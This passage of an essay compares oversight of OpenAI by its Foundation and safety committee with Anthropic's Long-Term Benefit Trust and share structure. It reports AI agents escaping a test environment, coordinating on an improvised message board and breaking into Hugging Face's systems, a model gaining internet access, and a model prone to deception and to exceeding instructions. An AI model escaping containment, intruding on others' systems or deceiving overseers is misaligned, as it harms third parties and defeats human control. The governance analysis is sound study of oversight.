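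The agreement contains no clause that lets a large majority of shareholders abolish the Foundation's rights. It calls the Foundation's power to appoint directors "sole", but not its power to remove them. Even if shareholders could also remove directors, the Foundation would choose the replacements. The easiest way to end the arrangement would be for the Foundation's own board to agree to it, so it matters a great deal who sits on that board.

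The Foundation also has a large financial stake in the company. Not For Private Gain puts it at close to $200 billion. If a delayed release reduced the company's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $2 billion, twice the $1 billion minimum it planned to spend over a year. The mission-only rule forbids the company's directors to consider such a loss in safety decisions, but it does not remove the temptation to do so.

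### Directors who serve on both boards

When the restructuring took effect, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. The Foundation's directors were therefore supposed to supervise a board made up almost entirely of themselves, and had little of the "managerial distance" that seems to help companies owned by Danish foundations.

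In July 2026, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY joined the boards of both the Foundation and the company. Both are chief executives of banks that are OpenAI customers. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, interpreted the appointments as preparation for selling shares to the public, possibly in 2027. Taylor, who chairs both boards, said their experience would matter as OpenAI served more businesses and people.

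The agreements also required the Foundation to appoint, within a year of the restructuring, a second director who would serve only on its board. On September 9, 2026, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led alignment research at OpenAI. The *OpenAI Report Card*, by critics of the restructuring, complains that the appointment came only about six weeks before the deadline and suggests it was a public relations move after a summer of safety incidents. It counts nine of the Foundation's 11 directors as members of both boards.

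California's text refers to "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director". Read literally, this might have required an existing director to leave the company's board, which would have reduced the overlap more than adding a newcomer did. Delaware's version requires only two directors who do not serve on the company's board, and even the critics accept that Christiano's appointment met this requirement.

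The nine directors who sit on both boards can outvote Kolter and Christiano. A majority of the 11 directors is six, so the two would need support from four of the nine to replace a company director or to block a change in the Foundation's rights.

Still, a company that wanted an uncritical overseer would be unlikely to choose Christiano. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He also asked the world to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which is a sensible standard for his own committee too.

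Several other directors have business ties to OpenAI. Before Christiano joined, Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten directors as having commercial links to the company or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and D'Angelo runs Quora, a major customer. The *OpenAI Report Card* adds that Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held personal stakes in the chip maker Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it. The California agreement requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but it lets the company's board decide whether an outside interest could compromise a director's judgment. It doesn't include the fixed limits that stock exchanges add.

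Musk's lawyers argued at trial that OpenAI had sidelined its nonprofit. OpenAI called the lawsuit an attempt to undermine a competitor, since Musk owns a rival AI company. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). The jury did not have to decide how well OpenAI's new structure works.

### A committee without its own staff

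The committee has become more independent of management since OpenAI created it. When OpenAI announced it in May 2024, Altman was a member, so he was helping to oversee his own decisions (OpenAI, 2024). He left that September, and the board made it an independent oversight committee under Kolter, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). By November 2025 it had four members (Fortune, 2025). Kolter was then the only Foundation director who wasn't on the company's board, so the other three must have served on both boards.

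Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a policy for handling dangerous capabilities, an internal group recommends safeguards for a risky model, and the company's leaders make the first decision by approving or rejecting them. The safety committee, whose members are part-time directors, oversees those decisions and has to notice a problem before it can step in.

Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help the committee supervise the company. The Foundation hired its first full-time staff in March 2026, mainly to give grants. At the trial, Taylor called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The front page of the Foundation's website presents three grant programs and does not mention overseeing the company.

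The written rules do not cause this weakness. The company must provide the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation could therefore demand a team of investigators for the committee, but its board may be less inclined to ask because it shares nine of its 11 members with the company.

The committee also depends on the company's safety teams, which have changed repeatedly. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* describes the preparedness team as the third safety group OpenAI had dissolved. The team's leader stayed to work on the risks of self-improving AI, but the company's head of safety left in July 2026.

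### Releases and training runs

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's sworn testimony of May 2026. He said that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, and that its questions or requests for data had delayed a release on many other occasions. He said the company had not pushed back. He did not publicly identify the models or say how long the delays lasted.

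This is a better record than most boards that guard a company's mission can show. Not For Private Gain, which is generally critical of OpenAI, called it encouraging. But a company may accept a delay without argument either because it respects the committee or because the delay does it little harm. The length of each delay would help show which reason applied.

The committee faced a more severe test in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing escaped from a closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain reconstructed the events from statements by OpenAI and others. The agents had been communicating through an improvised internal message board since May 12. On June 27, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed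 a server on July 4, and OpenAI resumed testing three days later. It recognized its own models' role only about a week afterwards, once Hugging Face had made the attack public.

Employees made decisions about safety at each of these points, and OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the committee. Kolter has the right to all the information the company's directors regularly receive, but that would not have helped if the directors did not know either. To check for itself, as the auditors in Gujarat could, the committee would need staff with access to the company's systems.

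After the attack, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". This oversight began after the damage and is the committee's only publicly confirmed role in the episode.

OpenAI then slowed down several times:

- In August it paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, a method that trains models through rewards, on hold for longer. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, called this the first time that OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety.
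- From September 20 to October 1 it paused training and testing of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).
- In late September it canceled the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to exceed its instructions.

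No public evidence shows that the committee ordered any of these steps. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* links the August measures to the Hugging Face attack and to signs that another model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability. OpenAI's policy required stronger safeguards during development at that level, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed work on Astra for this reason. OpenAI's head of safety systems, who is not on the committee, explained the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra.

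The committee may have pressed for the pauses in private, or executives may have acted first and the committee agreed. Either way, OpenAI accepted real burdens, including new safeguards that it expected to increase the computing needed for parts of training by about 20%. The pauses are evidence about the company's caution at a time of intense public attention, but they do not show whether the committee could have imposed a pause on unwilling executives.

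It is unclear whether the committee can stop a training run. The California agreement gives it an approval right over the company's actions on safety and security, and the power to require measures "up to and including halting the release" of a model. The Hugging Face attack happened during training and testing, before any release. The contract that defines the approval right might settle the question, but OpenAI has not published it.

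Not For Private Gain also faults the policy the committee oversees, the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had not updated since April 2025. The framework contained no safeguards for models at the Critical level because the company had planned to add them before any model reached that level. In August OpenAI promised an update. Jackson credits the company for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra but argues that no private company should make such a decision alone.

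The attorneys general can intervene, which no outsider could do in the Ben & Jerry's case. The *OpenAI Report Card* notes that California's attorney general has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack.

### A letter from three dismissed employees

In October 2026, OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety, and they wrote to its safety committee and two of its advisory bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR, an outside group that investigated the Hugging Face attack.

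Their letter gives one side's account of several accusations. The three deny leaking to the press. They say Korbak and Mikita Balesni dealt with outsiders as part of their jobs, and that Balesni did so in discussion with board members and senior executives. Jasmine Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked the company to end this access, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. If OpenAI has evidence that contradicts this account, the dismissals may have been justified.

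The letter asks OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside auditors, to avoid changes that make its models' reasoning harder to monitor, and to set clear rules for working with outside groups. It doesn't ask OpenAI to rehire the three.

The dismissals matter to the committee, whatever the reasons for them, because employees are one of its few sources of information outside management's formal reports. The 2023 board learned about Altman's conduct largely from Murati, who worked for him. The committee has no investigators, so it relies on employees like her to share what they know, and fear of dismissal could stop them from doing so even if the committee's powers stayed the same.

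### Assessors inside the company

In September 2026, Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first four groups. They could provide some of the expertise the committee lacks.

Their assignments are narrower than Altman's promise suggested. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their own training or oversight. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's tests for behavior such as deception.

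NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of another safety research group, who said that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly walk back.

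OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for such work. It said that it expects to deepen the relationships over time and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors, since nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them, but agreed that the program fell short of Altman's promise.

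The questions about pay, selection, information and later work apply to these assessors as to any overseer. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which should help with the problem of later work. But OpenAI chose the assessors and agreed the limits of what each may examine, much as the factories in Gujarat chose their auditors under the old system. It can also redact confidential information before the assessors publish. Apollo negotiated the right to explain publicly what it was not allowed to see, so readers will at least be able to judge how far to trust its findings.

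The assessors would be more independent of management if they worked for the Foundation. The committee could then choose them, decide what they examine and receive their findings before the company edits them. The Foundation could ask for this under the California agreement when the first pilots end.

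## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust choose some of the company's directors, and since 2026 they have had the right to choose a majority. The trustees do not run the company or sit on its board. At OpenAI, by contrast, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to supervise.

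### A trust with a purpose instead of beneficiaries

Anthropic organized the Long-Term Benefit Trust as a purpose trust under Delaware law. A purpose trust holds property for a goal, while most trusts hold it for particular people, such as a donor's children. Anthropic gave the trust the company's own goal of responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

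The trust holds Class T stock, a share class that Anthropic added to its charter in 2023. The stock gives the trust no claim on profits but lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors. That number was to rise from one of five directors to two and then three as time passed and Anthropic raised more money. Anthropic promised the trust a majority within four years.

The trust has seats for five trustees, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that they may renew their terms without limit. Because only the trustees vote, the company cannot remove a trustee by declining to renew their term. A majority of the trustees, however, can drop a dissenter within a year.

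The trust also has a right to advance notice of some major actions. These include transferring a sufficiently capable AI model to someone else and transferring a majority of the company's shares, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes a power to block important decisions, but this is probably too strong, since Anthropic's own account mentions only notice. Trustees who dislike a plan have to persuade the directors to stop it, or replace the directors they elected.

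An override clause, which Anthropic calls a "failsafe", lets a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to rise as the trust gained seats.

### Why the designers wanted a different kind of shareholder

Anthropic's case for the trust starts with the risks that AI models can create for the public. Unlike customers and suppliers, who can refuse a bad deal, members of the public have no contract with the company and cannot negotiate over these risks. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors may consider the public's interests, but they still answer only to shareholders. The trust is meant to change that by having trustees who gain nothing from a higher share price elect most of the directors.

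John Morley of Yale Law School and colleagues, who helped design the trust, explain the legal reasoning behind it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. They present the trust as an addition to the public benefit corporation form, and they defend the override clause as protecting shareholders from the trustees' actions.

Another reason Anthropic gave for the clause was that the trust was an experiment, and that nobody was likely to get such a structure right at the first attempt. If every change needed the trustees' agreement, it would be hard to deal with trustees who misused their power or to fix a drafting error that paralyzed the board. This is a fair point, and the Hershey trustees' attempt to sell the company shows that a mission's guardians can make choices that others consider disastrous. But a clause for correcting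 the trustees' mistakes can also be used to stop them from doing their job.

### Who the trustees have been

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, a research institute; Kanika Bahl of Evidence Action, a global health charity; Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US, a charity; and Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026. Anthropic therefore picked its own first overseers, and those five or people they elected have chosen every later trustee.

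Matheny left within months to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left in April 2024 for a government post. By October 2026 only Shah, who chairs the trust, remained from the original group, and one of the five seats was empty. The other trustees were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist; and Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair, who joined that summer.

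The empty seat had belonged to Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who joined the trust in January 2026. Anthropic described the trustees' work at the time as selecting directors and advising the board and the company's leaders. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Cuéllar left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer.

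Nothing suggests that Cuéllar was lenient in the hope of a job. But the rule against a financial stake applies to trustees only while they serve, and his move shows the others that serving can lead to a well-paid job at the company. His situation is closer to the patent examiners' than to the SEC lawyers', because he went to work for the organization he had overseen. A waiting period before trustees could join the company would reduce the temptation to be lenient, while still letting them work elsewhere in the industry.

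Anthropic's management has no vote on new trustees, but Zinner reports that the trustees must notify the board's nominating and governance committee before appointing one. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article. Notice does not give the committee a veto, but trustees who need to work with the company may not want to appoint someone its president objects to.

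### A majority that lasted less than six weeks

The trust was slow to use its power over the board. Its predecessor, a committee that Anthropic planned in 2021, was due to elect its first director in 2023. The trust elected Jay Kreps, chief executive of the software company Confluent, in May 2024. It was due to gain a second seat that July and a third that November, according to a timetable reported that year. It did not fill the second until May 2025, when it chose Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix.

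In February 2026, a revised charter gave the trust the right to elect four of the seven directors. Chris Liddell, a former White House official, joined the board that month. The announcement did not state who had chosen him, but loops infers that the trust did, because other shareholders had already filled all the seats they controlled. On April 14, the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, and Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust now formed a majority.

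Kreps resigned on May 22, which loops attributes to a probable conflict of interest. That left three directors elected by the trust, the two Amodeis, and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. Under the charter, the chief executive could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. The trust's directors could win a vote 4–3 when all seven seats were full, but with one seat empty, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could decide a 3–3 split.

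The trustees could have restored their majority at any time by electing someone. The seat was still vacant about four and a half months after Kreps left, when loops described the board on October 7. The delay may have had ordinary causes, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, a new director would have needed careful vetting, and the trust itself was short of members. But the effect was the same as if management had taken the seat away, and no one had to break a rule. A charter could prevent this by giving the trust's remaining directors the vacant seat's vote until the trustees fill it.

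All the directors the trust elected joined the board under the current chief executive, so they are co-opted by the usual definition. This is weaker evidence of his influence over them than it would be at an ordinary company, because he has no formal role in choosing them.

### Five kinds of stock

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. The company sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) summarizes the new structure's five classes of common stock on its cover.

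| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | Yes | One vote per share, but 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
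| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Votes only on certain limited matters |

In the general vote, shareholders decide most of the questions put to them and elect three of the seven directors. The founders can fill those three seats even if every other shareholder objects. The trust elects the other four directors, although Zinner notes that one of those seats requires additional approval. If that approval must come from outside the trust, the trustees can fill only three seats on their own, one short of a majority.

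According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, a majority of the founders must agree on how to cast their joint vote. If they cannot, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the founders' control depends on a majority of them agreeing.

The extra votes protect the founders well from outside shareholders, which was their purpose according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google owns 13.4%, but neither can vote those shares on general matters. Even a hostile bidder who bought every Class A share would have a minority of the general vote.

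Nasdaq usually requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts Anthropic as a "controlled company." KSL attributes this exemption to the trust's power over the board. The trust is meant to keep directors independent of management, yet the exemption allows Daniela Amodei to sit on the nominating committee. Guo and Masulis found that boards became tougher on chief executives when executives left such committees. Having an executive on the committee probably does less harm at Anthropic, because the trust elects four directors whatever the committee recommends.

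### Who can overrule the trustees

In 2023, Anthropic described two ways to change the trust. The trustees can agree on a change with the board or the other shareholders, or a sufficiently large majority of shareholders can impose one without the trustees' agreement. Some press reports put the threshold for that majority at 85%.

The company's charter did not contain the second route when loops examined it shortly before the listing. It allowed Class T stock to be converted into ordinary shares only if the trust and large majorities of other classes consented. So loops concluded that the shareholders' override must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. That would make sense legally, because Delaware law generally gives a class of stock its own vote on charter amendments that would damage its special rights, so shareholders who wanted to act against the trustees' wishes would need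 some power over the trust itself.

The October filing changed who holds the votes. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from it that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Class E stock would fit that reading, since it gives employees a vote only on limited matters, which *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes as specified protections.

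An 85% threshold and a joint decision by founders and employees would have different consequences, which a rough calculation can show. Suppose first that the override needed 85% of the general vote. The founders' share of that vote is

50.1 + 49.9 × *f*,

where *f* is the fraction of Class A stock that they own. Lichtenberg reports that each founder has about 240 million Class A shares, or 1.68 billion for all seven. The number of Class A shares can be estimated from a charitable fund that Anthropic created, which holds 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company. That implies roughly 17 billion shares of all kinds. Amazon, Google and the fund together hold about 33% without general votes, which leaves at most 11.4 billion Class A shares. On these figures *f* is about 0.15, and the founders have roughly 57% of the general vote.

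They would need another 28 percentage points, or about 65% of the Class A votes held by others. Anyone who gathered slightly more than 30% of all Class A votes could stop them. Investors who bought in the public offering could not do this alone, because their shares carry only about 5% of the general vote.

The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If the recipients voted independently, the founders' share would drop to between 51% and 52%, and an 85% majority would be somewhat harder to assemble. But giving away shares does not always transfer the votes. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei votes the shares held by two charities.

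If the override instead needed the consent of the founders and the employees, each voting as a class, public investors would have no say, and only the employees could protect the trust from the founders. Mowshowitz worked from the filing that created both classes, so his reading probably describes the listed company more accurately. Both accounts could also be correct if the employees' votes count toward an 85% total.

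The founders cannot overrule the trustees by themselves on either account, but no one else can do so without them. The threshold is 85% of the general vote, and Class A shareholders would fall far short of it even if they all agreed. In practice, the override clause that Morley and colleagues described as a safeguard for shareholders has therefore become one for the founders. It protects well against investors who want faster profits, but much less well against the company's own leaders, including its chief executive and president.

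The weakness would matter most if the trust's four directors dismissed Dario Amodei as chief executive, which they would have the votes to do. The founders could keep him on the board and then ask employees to help them change the trust. At OpenAI in 2023, employees had to threaten to leave before the board took Sam Altman back. Anthropic's employees could have a formal vote, and since many of them own shares, they might have a financial reason to side with management. They might equally refuse, because people who joined for the company's mission could decide that the trustees were right, and a ballot would let them say so without risking their jobs.

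### The case that the trust is powerless

Critics warned long before the listing that shareholders might be able to override the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that the public could not judge the trust's power without knowing how many shareholders it would take to abolish it. If a modest majority of investors could do so, the trustees could never act against them.

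The same post questioned a clause that lets Anthropic, and shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough, sue the trustees to enforce the trust agreement. But a purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue if the trustees neglected their duties, so the agreement has to give someone else that right. A lawsuit would also succeed only if the trustees had broken the rules.

But shareholders have much more reason to sue trustees who sacrifice profit for safety than trustees who do nothing while the company takes dangerous risks. Anthropic has not described a role for any public official like that of the attorneys general who set conditions on OpenAI's restructuring. Members of the public, whose interests the trust exists to protect, are in much the same position as Ben & Jerry's customers, who could not enforce that company's social mission.

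The criticism was harder to answer because two documents were still private in early October 2026: the trust agreement and a "voting agreement" to which the trust appeared to be a party. loops pointed out that the voting agreement might require the trust to elect directors in a particular way and called on Anthropic to publish both documents. There may be nothing troubling in either, but when a company asks the public to rely on an insulation rule, people have little reason to do so if they cannot read it.

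The evidence since then counts against the most pessimistic view. The trust has elected at least four directors, and the investors with the largest stakes turned out to have no general voting rights to use against it. But the critics were right that electing directors whom management welcomes doesn't show that the trust could elect someone management opposes.

### What the trustees have influenced

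The trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, according to Popular AI's account of the filing. They can influence decisions by giving advice, or indirectly through the directors they choose. Under Anthropic's 2024 policy on dangerous capabilities, the board had to consult the trust before changing the policy, and executives had to share their assessment of a risky model with the trustees before going ahead.

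The trustees reportedly influenced the April 2026 release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations, to help them secure their software. Limiting the release presumably reduced Anthropic's sales, but executives had good reasons of their own for caution, including the risk of blame for a serious cyberattack. It is therefore hard to tell whether the trustees changed the outcome or supported a decision that management already favored.

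No trustee is known to have publicly opposed Anthropic's management. This could mean that the trust is working well, since trustees who can replace directors seldom need to argue in public. It could equally mean that the trustees agree with management about nearly everything, or doubt that they would win. OpenAI's safety committee has at least one advantage here, because its chair testified under oath that the committee had twice formally asked for delays. Outsiders would learn more from a similar account by Anthropic's trustees, listing when they objected and what happened next, than they do from the charter.

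The trustees also cannot remove the financial pressure on the directors they elect. Anthropic has about $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, and Zinner reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. Rijo notes that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. If the board held back a profitable model for six months, Anthropic would still have to pay for the computers, and the delay might make some of the money harder to obtain. Google could therefore put pressure on the board without having a vote. Zinner cautions that having such contractual rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. The company also had about $117 billion in new cash from the listing, which should make a delay easier to afford for a while.

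### Good governance or safety

Mowshowitz makes a different criticism, that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The appointments support this view. Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan all ran large companies, and Liddell came from business and government. In October 2026 none of the four trustees was mainly an AI safety researcher, although the registration statement lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise trustees should have. Christiano, the clearest example of such a researcher, left after less than a year.

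These choices have some advantages. Experienced executives know how managers present bad news, and they have enough money and reputation to withstand a quarrel with a chief executive. Companies in Narasimhan's industry have to prove that their products are safe before selling them. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL, so the trust's appointees hold the posts where safety objections are most likely to arise.

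But independent directors do worse at companies that outsiders find hard to understand, and a company developing frontier AI is among the hardest. If researchers at Anthropic disagree about whether a model is hiding its abilities, a committee of two part-time directors will struggle to decide who is right. In Anthropic's original description of the trust, the trustees receive notice of certain actions but have no right to inspect the company's work themselves. Hiring expert staff who report to the trust, or appointing an AI safety researcher to the vacant trustee seat, could make up for much of this.

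The trust's composition will matter more as the founders leave. Class F stock disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. Class A shareholders would then control the general vote but elect only three directors, and the trust would be the most powerful body at Anthropic. Many future trustees will never have worked with the people who wrote the trust's purpose.

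KSL reports that the board would also become staggered at that point, with three-year terms. Investors could not win a majority while the trust elects four of the seven directors, so staggering would add most protection if the trust ever lost its Class T rights. It might also restrict the trust, because Delaware's usual limit on removing directors from a staggered board could also bind the trustees. Unless the charter makes an exception for Class T, trustees might have to wait up to three years to replace a director they had chosen badly.
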